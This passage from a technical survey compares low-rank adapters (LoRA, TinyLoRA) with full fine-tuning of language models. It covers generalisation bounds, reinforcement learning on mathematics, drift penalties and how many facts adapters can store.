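Generalisation bounds limit how much luck can contribute. An adapter stored in C bits is one of at most 2^C possibilities. The fewer possibilities there are, the less likely it is that one of them did well by chance, and more training examples also make luck less likely. With m independent examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

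training accuracy − true accuracy ≤ √((C · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

This limit is useless for ordinary adapters. A rank-16 adapter for Llama-2-7B has 40 million parameters, or 640 million bits at two bytes each. With the 395,000 examples in MetaMathQA, the formula gives a maximum gap of about 2,400 percentage points. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points. Lowering the bound to 10 points would take about 22 billion examples.

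Compressing an adapter reduces the number of examples needed for a guarantee, but not nearly enough. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) compressed a rank-16 mathematics adapter for Mistral-7B to about one bit per number and kept 86% of its improvement on GSM8K. At that rate, an adapter with 40 million numbers would still need 1.4 billion examples for a 10-point guarantee.

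Kratsios, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters*, proved a bound specifically for LoRA. It covers fully connected networks in which one of the two adapter matrices stays at its random starting values. For a loss between 0 and 1, the gap between training and test loss is at most:

4 · min{1, 6√(qA/N)} + a small term for confidence

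Here q is the number of trained values, N is the number of examples, and A depends on the network's depth and the size of its weights. One of the two matrices in a rank-16 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 values. Even if only those values are trained and A is only 1, it takes more than 38 million examples to bring the bound below 1.

The bound grows roughly with the square root of the rank, so it is about four times as large at rank 256 as at rank 16. The actual gap can be far below the bound, so rank 256 does not necessarily overfit four times as much. Jang and colleagues also bound how far an adapter falls short of the best possible solution. That bound depends on the size of the best weight change and the number of examples, but not directly on the adapter's rank.

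*Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (Arunan J, 2026) makes the stronger claim that, if the ideal change has rank r*, choosing a higher rank r without regularisation should increase the error in proportion to r · d/n, where d is the width and n the number of examples. The proof assumes that a low-rank change is exactly right and that the loss around it is shaped like a bowl. With d = 4,096, n = 10,000 and r = 8, r · d/n is about 3.3, which is larger than a typical loss per token even before multiplying by an unknown constant.

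In support, Arunan J reports that validation loss rose at high ranks on small classification models. The paper also claims that the results of Biderman and colleagues match the prediction, but accuracy on new problems rose with rank on all four of their datasets.

### A guarantee for reinforcement learning

In July 2026, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained useful guarantees by making the adapter extremely small. They started from Qwen3.5-4B and worked in three steps:

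1. They trained a "teacher" by reinforcement learning, using an ordinary rank-64 LoRA adapter.
2. They trained a "student" to match the teacher's token probabilities on answers that the student wrote itself. The student used TinyLoRA, a much smaller kind of adapter, with 3,984 trainable numbers.
3. They rounded each of those numbers to one of five values and compressed the result to between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, which is less than a kilobyte.

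The bound has nearly the same form as the formula above, with small terms added because the model's answers are random and the team estimated accuracy from a sample of problems. In mathematics, the student's adapter took 7,726 bits and the dataset had 456,285 problems, so the bound on the gap is about 9 points, plus 2 for the sampling.

Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. On database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 56% with 95% confidence, while the student scored 64% and the base model 4%. Some of that improvement may come from learning the strict answer format, since answers in the wrong format earned no credit.

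The guarantee covers only the student, which kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. Ordinary LoRA on the same 4-billion-parameter model gave vacuous bounds however coarsely the team rounded the numbers. The result does not favour LoRA over full fine-tuning as a way to learn the task, because the bound depends only on the final model, not on how it was found. A fully fine-tuned teacher could have trained the same student.

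### Why these bounds do not cover forgetting

All these bounds concern new examples from the same source as the training data. A guarantee for mathematics problems doesn't cover history or everyday English, so it would still hold if the model lost those abilities. Such losses are possible even when the change to the model has a short description, because a single bit is enough to choose between leaving the model alone and setting all its weights to zero.

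Zhu and colleagues give a bound for other domains, but it requires test questions with known answers from each one. If nobody used those questions to choose the adapter, the bound doesn't depend on the adapter's size. With 4,096 questions and 64 answers to each, the true accuracy is at most about 2.4 points below the measured accuracy, at 95% confidence. The same calculation works for a fully fine-tuned model, so developers who want assurance about forgetting are better off testing for it than relying on an adapter's size in bits. The calculation also works for the target task, where 4,096 fresh problems would give a tighter guarantee than the compression bound.

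David and colleagues found a link between compression and forgetting. They trained adapters on mathematics questions paired with the right final answers but with worked solutions from other problems. This lowered Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K accuracy from 77.6% to 23.7%, but heavily compressing the adapter raised it to 82.9%. On harder mathematics, the compressed adapter kept 97% of the base model's accuracy, while an adapter trained on correct solutions kept only 44%. Much of the benefit on GSM8K came from shrinking the weight change, and the team cautions that the result does not show that shorter adapters generally do better outside their training task.

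### Where theory and experiment meet

The rank an adapter needs depends on the task, in both theory and experiment. In Zeng and Lee's theorems, the required rank falls as the base model gets closer to the target, which fits the success of rank-1 adapters on easy classification tasks. In the kernel theory, the sufficient rank rises with the amount of data, which fits Thinking Machines Lab's finding that lower-rank adapters fell behind sooner.

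The theorems are too loose to show whether rank 16 or rank 256 is better. The representation results favour high ranks, while the generalisation bounds and Kim and colleagues' curvature estimates favour low ones. In experiments on code and mathematics, higher ranks mostly do better, at least until the adapter is large enough for the data.

Proving that LoRA must fall short of full fine-tuning requires showing that no adapter of a given rank can do a particular task well. For purely linear networks, Zeng and Lee's formula does this by giving the smallest error that any such adapter can reach. For language models, the closest result is that an adapter file of 640 million bits cannot memorise more than 640 million bits of random data, however it is trained. No theorem yet shows how many bits a model needs to write good code.

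## Reinforcement learning on mathematics

A model that learns by trial and error may need to store far less than one that copies worked solutions. If so, even a tiny adapter should be large enough for reinforcement learning. In some experiments, models trained with a rank-1 adapter learned as much mathematics as fully fine-tuned models, and one team came close by training only 13 parameters. Two other teams found that adapters did worse than full fine-tuning or failed outright, but each team used a single learning rate for all the methods it compared.

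### From a reward to an update

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or something close to it. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and its advantage is that reward minus the average for all the attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. GRPO usually also divides the advantages by their standard deviation. Training then moves the weights in this direction:

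Σ advantage × ∇ log p(attempt)

Here ∇ log p(attempt) is the direction that makes an attempt more likely, so a negative advantage makes it less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that each attempt teaches the model about one bit. The direction that makes an attempt more likely depends only on the model and the text of the attempt, so a computer could calculate it before anyone marked the answer. The marks affect the update only through the advantage. In the notation of information theory:

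I(G; R | history) ≤ H(Adv)

G is the update, R is the unknown rule that decides which answers earn a reward, and I is the information the update carries about that rule. H(Adv) is the uncertainty in the advantage before marking. With right-or-wrong marking, H(Adv) is at most one bit per attempt. An attempt gives a full bit if the model succeeds half the time, about 0.47 bits if it succeeds 10% of the time, and nothing if it never succeeds. A supervised solution of 1,000 tokens can give about 1,000 bits.

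In one Thinking Machines Lab experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. The rewards for these attempts contain at most 320,000 bits of information, or one bit per attempt. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters and, at 2 bits per parameter, could store about 19 times that amount. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on 5.3 million attempts, and Thinking Machines Lab predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result.

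The argument limits only what a model can learn from the rewards. An update can contain more than that because, as Tan and colleagues point out, a model can still store answers that it often produces. The argument also doesn't show that a rank-1 change can express the right behaviour, or that training will find it. Thinking Machines Lab adds that the argument may apply only to policy-gradient methods like GRPO, since other algorithms could learn more from each attempt.

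### Rank 1 against full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines Lab tested the prediction by training Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and on the harder MATH problems, searching for the best learning rate separately for each method. Even at rank 1, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of reinforcement learning. It also did well over a wider range of learning rates. As in supervised training, the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, and adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than adapters on the MLP layers.

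The team chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining included material that improves its mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. But for a larger experiment they used Qwen3-8B-Base and DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 problems that are generally harder than those in MATH. With the best learning rate for each method, models trained with full fine-tuning and with adapters of different ranks improved almost identically. Their scores were also similar on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Under both methods, the models wrote longer solutions and began to check their work and backtrack.

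Other trials found similar results at higher ranks. Li and colleagues describe an earlier study of LLaMA-7B in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning, with rewards based on human preferences instead of checked answers. *SRPO* (2026) reports that a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a shortfall of less than one of the test's 30 questions. SRPO also trains the model to match token probabilities, which gives the model more than one bit of information per attempt, so this result is a weaker test of the argument.

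### Thirteen trained numbers

The smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model still has millions of parameters. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, designed a much smaller one called TinyLoRA. It changes each weight matrix as follows:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W and hold the output directions, sizes and input directions of its r strongest components. Each P is a fixed r × r matrix of random numbers, and training changes only v₁ to vᵤ. The team used r = 2 because higher values made performance worse. The adapter therefore measures the input along the two strongest input directions of W, mixes the two results in fixed random ways, and adds the mixtures along the two strongest output directions, in amounts set by the trained numbers.

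In TinyLoRA, several matrices can share the same trained numbers. Qwen2.5-7B has 196 matrices that TinyLoRA can adapt, so with 196 trained numbers, each matrix can have its own. With 13, about 15 matrices share each number.

In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and with supervised training. For each adapter size, they tried seven learning rates and averaged the results over three random seeds. The model scored 76% before training. With 13 trained parameters, it reached 91% with reinforcement learning and 83% with supervised training. With 120, it reached 95% and 84%, respectively. Supervised training worked best with at least a million parameters.

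The adapter's thirteen 16-bit numbers can hold only 208 bits. The model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three epochs, so the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. The adapter could store less than 0.3% of that, which suggests that most of the improvement required very little information. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already contained the knowledge needed to solve the problems and that training only had to change its style, for example by making its solutions longer.

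One proposed explanation for why supervised training needs a larger adapter than reinforcement learning does is that a written solution doesn't indicate which of its tokens matter, so the model has to learn the wording along with the method. In reinforcement learning, features that help the model succeed appear more often in rewarded attempts, so their effects add up over many samples, while irrelevant details appear in both right and wrong attempts and their effects tend to cancel.

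The source of the training text may matter as much as the kind of feedback. In this experiment, the supervised model copied solutions written by others, while the reinforcement-learning model practised on its own solutions. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training might behave differently on the model's own output. Zhu, Alur and Kang's TinyLoRA student, described earlier, trained on its own answers and kept most of its teacher's accuracy, even though the teacher's feedback was much richer than a single reward. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes the related argument that the change from reinforcement learning is inherently low-dimensional. It tests this by training a LoRA adapter to copy an already trained model on just 100 problems.

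### Two baselines and harder problems

The size of TinyLoRA's improvement on GSM8K depends on which starting score is used. In the main comparison, the 7-billion-parameter model scores 76% before training and improves by 15 points. In the paper's table of harder benchmarks, the same model starts at 88.2% on GSM8K and reaches 91.8% with 13 trained parameters, an improvement of 3.6 points. The two experiments' different training problems cannot explain the gap between the starting scores, because both scores are for the untrained model.

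Morris and colleagues took the table's scores for the untrained model and for full fine-tuning from another team's earlier work. An untrained model's score can vary with the prompt and with how the grader finds the final answer, so the lower baseline may reflect correct solutions that were marked wrong because of their format. If so, part of the 15-point improvement came from learning the expected format. Full fine-tuning scored 91.7% on GSM8K, so the test was too easy to separate the methods.

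The harder tests leave more room for improvement. For these, the team trained on 8,523 difficult problems. The table shows average scores, in percent, across six tests, including GSM8K, the 2024 AIME and a set of olympiad problems.

| Model | Untrained | About 200 trained numbers | About 100,000 trained numbers | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 45.0 | 46.9 | 48.0 |
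| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | 43.7 | 55.0 | 59.5 |

On the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, training 196 parameters achieved 87% of full fine-tuning's improvement, and training 13 achieved 66%. The Math model achieved only 80% of the improvement even with 100,352 trained parameters, and ended 4.5 points behind full fine-tuning. About two-thirds of that gap comes from the AIME and another short competition test, where the fully fine-tuned model solved the equivalent of six more questions out of 70. Because the full fine-tuning scores came from another team's runs, differences in training may also have contributed to the gap.

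This gap doesn't show that ordinary LoRA would fall short, because the largest TinyLoRA adapter in the table has about a thirtieth as many parameters as a rank-1 LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B.

Qwen may also be unusually easy to improve. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters, but reached 85% on GSM8K with about 500. They note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, in which case training a few parameters might be enough to bring out solutions it had already learned. That concern applies less to Thinking Machines Lab's rank-1 results on GSM8K and MATH, which came from Llama.

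### A trial in which rank 1 failed

Yin, Wu and colleagues reached a different conclusion about rank 1 in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025). They took DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had already trained on reasoning examples, and trained it on about 17,400 mathematics problems for 1,024 steps. They then tested it on six problem sets. The paper's printed averages differ from the simple means of the six test scores, so the table gives both, in percent.

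| Method | Printed average | Simple mean |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5 | 34.5 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.9 | 37.8 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9 | 38.8 |
| DoRA, rank 32 | 46.6 | 40.6 |

By either measure, full fine-tuning beat rank-32 LoRA by a little over two points. By the simple means, though, rank-32 LoRA was no better than the base model, and rank-1 LoRA was two points worse. Yin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs a minimum expressivity that rank 1 doesn't provide.

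Insufficient storage is an unlikely explanation. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 1.2 million parameters, enough to store more than 2 million bits at the usual rate. Even if every batch contained 128 problems with eight attempts each, the model would have made only about a million attempts in total.

The learning rate is a more likely explanation. The main runs used 0.00001 for every method, and one rate is unlikely to have suited both LoRA and full fine-tuning. If 0.00001 was a good rate for full fine-tuning, the best rate for LoRA was probably several times higher. If it was a good rate for LoRA, it was probably too high for full fine-tuning, and better tuning could have widened the gap.

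The team's test of learning rates is inconclusive. They tried lower rates for LoRA but none above 0.00001. Halving the rate changed the reported average only from 42.5% to 42.3%. This could mean LoRA works well over a wide range of rates, or that it was barely learning at either one. Another row in that comparison, for the original rate, exactly repeats the scores of the variant rsLoRA, so it adds no information.

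Some evidence suggests that a higher learning rate alone would not have helped. In *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization*, the JD team trained the same model on the same dataset with rank-64 adapters and a learning rate of 0.000001. Raising the learning rate gave no reliable improvement and often hurt performance, while raising the scaling factor α gave the best overall results. Yin and colleagues kept α at 64 in their main runs, which may have put LoRA at a disadvantage, but nobody has shown that better settings would have closed this gap.

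The differences are also small for such a noisy comparison. Rank 16 beat rank 32, although a higher rank can represent every update that a lower one can. DoRA led LoRA by 4.1 points on the 1.5-billion-parameter model but by only 0.2 on a 7-billion-parameter model, which the team did not fully fine-tune.

### Collapse at high rank

Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, saw the opposite pattern, in which small adapters worked and large ones failed. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the 5,399 hardest problems in DeepMath, starting from the base model with no supervised training. In the main runs, accuracy was between 76% and 79% at ranks from 1 to 32, and 73.1% at rank 64. It fell to 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256, a drop they call rank collapse.

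Rank 1 also did well here, reaching 79.3%, compared with 77.3% for full fine-tuning with the same random seed. Full fine-tuning averaged 73.2% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points, so the 2-point difference is weak evidence that rank 1 is better. But the result contradicts the claim that reinforcement learning always needs more than rank 1.

The collapse is far too large to be noise of this kind. The pair repeated ranks 8, 64 and 256 with a second seed and saw nearly the same pattern. They did not repeat rank 128, where accuracy first collapsed in the main runs. They also varied the batch size, always training for one pass through the problems, so larger batches meant fewer updates. The scores are in percent.

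| LoRA rank | Batch size 64 (674 updates) | Batch size 128 (337 updates) | Batch size 256 (168 updates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 78.1 | 64.0 | 20.3 |
| 64 | 73.1 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| 128 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 256 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

The training curves at a batch size of 256 show that the high-rank adapters never started to learn, rather than learning and then breaking down. The rank-8 adapter was still improving when training stopped, so it mainly needed more updates.

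Kazakov and Javat used a learning rate of 0.00001 and α = 32 at every rank, so the multiplier α/r fell from 32 at rank 1 to 0.125 at rank 256. The first version of "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" used the same multiplier at rank 256, and raising α later improved its large adapters greatly. The reinforcement-learning adapters might have failed for the same reason, with steps too small for learning to get started before training ended.

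Unstable training is another possible explanation. Training in this set-up collapsed under every method when the learning rate was constant, so the pair used a rate that rose at the start and then declined. Testing several learning rates and values of α at rank 128 would help distinguish these explanations. Larger steps should restore learning if the original steps were too small, while smaller steps should restore it if training was unstable.

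The pair attribute the collapse to the combination of rank, batch size, training length and learning-rate schedule. They acknowledge that tuning each rank separately could move the point of collapse, and note that Thinking Machines Lab saw no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model.

Kazakov and Javat recommend DoRA and QuanTA as more stable, but the evidence for DoRA is weaker than it looks. They tested DoRA only up to rank 64, where ordinary LoRA also worked at the main batch size. At larger batch sizes, rank-16 DoRA did only slightly better than rank-8 LoRA (67.6% against 64.0%, and 22.5% against 20.3%).

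The scores seem to measure accuracy during training, since those at the largest batch size match the final values on the training curves. Training made only one pass through the data, so each problem was new when the model tried it, and memorised answers are not a concern. Even so, success on this dataset did not carry over well to 60 recent AIME problems, on which the rank-16 model scored 10.0% and the fully fine-tuned model 1.4%, each in a single run.

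The base model mattered more than the choice of adapter. Llama-3.1-8B and Apertus scored below 4% on the hard problems with every adapter tested. This fits the one-bit argument, because a model that almost never succeeds gets almost no information from its rewards.

### Why small adapters might be enough

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared models' stored weights before and after training. Supervised training left 0.6% to 19% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% unchanged.

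Sparse updates need not have low rank. A change to one entry in each row and column of a matrix leaves nearly all its entries alone but can still have full rank. Many changes were also too small to register in the 16-bit format used for the weights. At a higher learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

The stronger evidence concerns the directions of the updates. Reinforcement learning barely changed the base model's strongest singular directions or their sizes, while supervised training changed both much more. The team explains this in two steps:

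1. The model trains on its own attempts, so each update tends to change its output only slightly.
2. In a pretrained model, small changes in output tend to come from changes to the weaker directions, because the strongest ones have a large effect on behaviour.

The team suggests that a low-rank adapter can approximate such updates, and that freezing the base weights also discourages changes to the strongest directions. They say small adapters should therefore match full fine-tuning "at least in the short run". Their LoRA runs lasted only 200 steps and had no full fine-tuning baseline, so they propose an explanation for Thinking Machines Lab's result but don't test that result.

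TinyLoRA does not fit part of this account, because it changes only the strongest directions and still works well. Reinforcement learning may usually avoid these directions, even though it can work when it changes them. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that PiSSA, which starts from the strongest directions, often collapsed at high learning rates. Yin and colleagues also saw PiSSA fall to 0.2%. But PiSSA needs a lower learning rate than LoRA in supervised training too, so these failures may be due more to the size of the steps than to their direction.

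A robotics study, *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), offers a different explanation, in which the adapter finds a different solution from full fine-tuning. The study trained models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. Cutting the full fine-tuning updates down to rank 64 after training lowered the success rate from 94.1% to 87.0%. Yet adapters trained from the start did about as well as full fine-tuning, although their weight changes barely resembled the full ones. If the same holds for language models, the rank of a full fine-tuning update is a poor guide to the rank an adapter needs.

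### Low rank in place of the drift penalty

In reinforcement learning, developers often add a penalty on drift, equal to a constant β times the KL divergence between the current model and a reference copy. The penalty takes extra computation because the reference copy must also process every attempt.

In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, published by Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL), Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) asked whether LoRA could replace this penalty. They trained the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on GSM8K for 300 steps in four ways. The reward included points for format as well as for the right answer, so it could exceed 1.

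| Method | Final reward with the penalty | Final reward without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | just below 4 | just below 4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 3 | 0 |

LoRA also drifted at most a tenth as much as full fine-tuning, with or without the penalty. The team then trained LoRA at ranks from 4 to 128 on Gemma and on 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models. Removing the penalty changed GSM8K accuracy by less than two points on average for each model and reduced training time by 5% to 11%. Drift increased with rank and was about ten times higher at rank 64 and above than at rank 16 and below.

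These results fit the idea that low rank keeps a model close to its starting point. But as in several earlier comparisons, low-rank adaptation and full fine-tuning used the same learning rate, here 0.000005. At an equal rate, full fine-tuning usually takes much larger effective steps, so a lower rate might have prevented its collapse. Full fine-tuning doesn't always need the penalty, either. Yin and colleagues trained full models without it, as did Kazakov and Javat, and neither team reports such a collapse in its main full fine-tuning runs.

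Low drift is also not an advantage if it means the model learned little. The MERL study does not report the untrained models' scores alongside its results, so the accuracy figures show only that the penalty made little difference. Rottman and colleagues call the results preliminary and note that they used one seed, fixed settings and short runs.

The team also proved an upper bound on drift that grows with rank. The proof covers a one-layer network that answers yes-or-no questions, and it assumes that A and B both start with random values, although B normally starts at zero. An upper bound cannot show that high-rank adapters will drift more, and the team presents this one only as a guide to intuition.

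*Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) also found that higher ranks let a model change more. On a small training budget, rank 256 changed the randomness of a model's output up to three times as much as rank 8. The higher rank helped DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model that was already good at mathematics, solve more problems within 16 attempts. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model also changed a lot, but got worse. Whether low rank helps may therefore depend on whether the model's early attempts are good enough to learn from.

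### What would reconcile the results

The amount of information in the rewards cannot explain the disagreement, because Yin and colleagues' rank-1 adapter had enough capacity to store it and Kazakov and Javat's failed adapters had far more than enough.

Differences in step size could explain much more. The robotics researchers report that a rank-4 adapter matched full fine-tuning once they made each update change the models' behaviour by the same amount. The same learning rate can produce very different changes in behaviour at different ranks, with different values of α, or under full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab searched for the best learning rate for each method and found that they performed equally well. The two teams that reported failures used one rate throughout their main comparisons.

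The starting models also differed. Thinking Machines Lab used base models, which still had much to learn about writing long solutions. Yin and colleagues used a model that had already learned this from examples. Full fine-tuning improved its simple mean by only 2.2 points, which makes it hard to tell one method from another. The remaining improvements in such a model may also require a higher rank than the early ones.

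Longer training might require a higher rank too. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that long training on mixed tasks left fewer weights unchanged than training only on mathematics from the same starting point. The rewards also supply more information as the number of attempts grows, so a long enough run could use up a very small adapter's capacity.

A good test would use one of the disputed models and search for the best learning rate and α at each rank, with a separate search for full fine-tuning. It would repeat the best runs with several seeds, train until scores stopped rising, and record how much each update changed the model's output. If rank 1 then matched full fine-tuning on new problems, the settings would have caused the failures. If it fell behind only late in training or only on certain models, both sides would be partly right.

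### Programming and other tasks

None of these studies directly compares LoRA with full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on programming, though researchers have used each method for it. Zhu, Alur and Kang used a rank-64 LoRA teacher for programming, but had no fully fine-tuned one. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports using LoRA for mathematics and puzzles but full fine-tuning for code "to maximize performance". This shows that the researchers expected full fine-tuning to work better for code, but they give no LoRA results for code that would test the expectation.

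The one-bit argument applies to programming with a small change. If the reward is the number of unit tests passed out of seven, each attempt has eight possible outcomes and provides at most three bits, still far less than an ordinary adapter can store. The weight changes also seem similar to those in mathematics. In *The Path Not Taken*, reinforcement learning on code left 46% and 53% of the weights unchanged in two models, compared with 54% for mathematics from the same starting point. Both findings suggest that LoRA should do well on programming, but all three models were fully fine-tuned.

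The closest comparison outside mathematics favours full fine-tuning. Kazakov and Javat trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 logic puzzles and tested it on new ones. Full fine-tuning scored 19.1%, and LoRA at rank 8 scored 11.8%. The model made about 80,000 attempts, so the adapter's 22 million parameters were more than enough to store the information in the rewards. Kazakov and Javat used fixed settings, as in the mathematics runs, and trained with only one seed.

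## What each method can reliably teach

Fine-tuning can store new facts in a model, teach it a way of solving problems, or change how it responds to requests. A score in mathematics or programming can rise for any of these reasons, so it is a poor guide to what the model has learned. Studies that teach one thing at a time show more clearly when the choice between low-rank adaptation and full fine-tuning matters.

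### Secrets that a reward cannot teach

A reward can confirm a right answer only if the model tries it. Tan and colleagues measured the effect of this limit by putting secret codes in a training set. Most of the questions required the model to read a detail, such as an ID number, from a made-up personnel record in the prompt. A few required a code that was not in the prompt. For example, the code for user80400 was 49, and the model could answer correctly only if it had stored that number during training.

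The team trained the same rank-4 adapter on a 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model in two ways, with supervised training and with GRPO. Each method made three passes through 2,000 prompts. One version of the data contained 18 two-digit codes of 6.6 bits each, and another contained 36 eight-digit numbers of 26.4 bits each. Supervised training stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit codes and 60% of the bits in the eight-digit numbers, while GRPO stored none in either case.

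In supervised training, the adapter stored much more information about a number when the number was repeated. It stored 4.5 bits of an eight-digit number that appeared once in the training set, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times, and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times.

Under GRPO, the model never produced any of the eight-digit numbers, so it had no successes to learn from. For each two-digit code that appeared 64 times, it made 1,536 attempts and got at most ten right. These successes made the right code slightly more probable, but still less probable than it would be under random guessing. GRPO's learning rate was a tenth of the one used in supervised training, which may have weakened the effect of the successes.

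The two kinds of training differed less on three-digit addition, which the base model already got right 77% of the time. Both raised accuracy to about 94%. Supervised training stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 examples, and GRPO stored about 57. During GRPO, the model often produced the right answer on this task, and each success reinforced the whole answer.

Both runs used LoRA, so comparing them shows the effect of the training objective rather than the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning with GRPO would probably also fail to teach the eight-digit numbers, because the model would still have to guess them before it could learn them.

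### Packing facts into an adapter

Supervised training can put thousands of facts into even a rank-1 adapter, the smallest ordinary kind. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about 21,036 facts from the DBpedia database, 14,373 of which it never got right. They then trained rank-1 adapters on its MLP layers to teach it between 1 and 3,000 of those missed facts.

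The model learned 500 facts almost perfectly, and 98% of the largest set of 3,000. Storage was not the limit, because an adapter of this kind has about 1.8 million parameters and, at 2 bits each, could hold more than 1,000 bits per fact. However, the test repeated the training questions, so it measured recall rather than the ability to use a fact in a new context.

The training also did damage. The original model declined to answer about 15% of the time, usually because it could not find or verify the information. After training on ten or more facts, it almost never declined. One model trained on ten facts gave the answer "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times. Scores on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, generally fell.

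Mixing in facts that the model already knew reduced the damage to its answers but left many of the new facts unlearned. With 3,000 new facts and no extra data, 23.5% of all the answers became less reliable. Adding ten known facts for each new one cut this to 14.9%, but the model learned only 48% of the new facts. Adding ten rewordings of each question instead let the model learn 99% of the new facts, but the damage was slightly greater than with no extra data.

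*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ranks from 2 to 1,024 on invented phone numbers and on false statements, such as that Paris is in Italy. Higher ranks stored more, and accuracy at a fixed rank fell as the amount of material grew. Low ranks probably failed because training did not use all the available capacity, as in the phone-book experiment by Xu and colleagues, although the paper describes the results as showing a finite capacity. The largest set in these tests had 20,000 tokens, or at most about 340,000 bits, while a rank-2 adapter on all the layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model could store about 10 million bits.

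The form of the training text also mattered. Back and colleagues taught a Llama model the contents of recent research papers and graded its answers to questions about them. The model scored 3.2 after training on the original text and 5.9 after training on questions and answers written from that text. Adding summaries and rewritten versions raised the score to 6.8. If an adapter trained on raw documents has poor recall, it is therefore worth trying rewritten documents before concluding that the rank is too low.

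### The same new facts under both methods

Neither of those studies included full fine-tuning. *Learning New Facts with QLoRA* (Zheng, Warichet and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods on facts that the model could not have known. The researchers took map data for 14 small cities and replaced every name with a code. One question was which place is nearest to POI-TRAIN-001802, and the answer is another code.

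The team trained Qwen3-4B on 1,938 examples for up to 100 epochs, using full fine-tuning and QLoRA, then tested it on the same facts in new wording. Before this training, the model got 9.9% right, about the same as guessing. The table shows the checkpoints that came closest to 95% accuracy, averaged over five runs. The last column compares their scores on five unrelated benchmarks with the base model's.

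| Method | New facts recalled (%) | Score kept on unrelated benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 76.1 | 96.9 |
| QLoRA, rank 8 | 79.4 | 97.5 |
| QLoRA, rank 16 | 93.3 | 89.9 |
| QLoRA, rank 32 | 94.6 | 73.3 |
| QLoRA, rank 64 | 90.4 | 38.8 |

Here, full fine-tuning learned less and forgot less than LoRA. LoRA at rank 16 learned far more with moderate forgetting, but rank 64 severely damaged the model. By the end of training, the rank 64 model scored 23.2% on HumanEval, compared with 79.2% for full fine-tuning.

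Zheng and colleagues conclude that rank controls the trade-off between learning and forgetting, but the size of the training steps could explain much of the pattern. They set α to twice the rank and used a learning rate of 0.0002 for every adapter. Under that rule for α, Chen, Villar and Hayou's theory predicts that the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the rank. If 0.0002 suited rank 8, it would be nearly three times too high for rank 64. Zheng and colleagues also chose learning rates by training loss, which doesn't measure forgetting. Training the rank-64 adapter at a lower learning rate would show whether its rank or its step size caused the forgetting.

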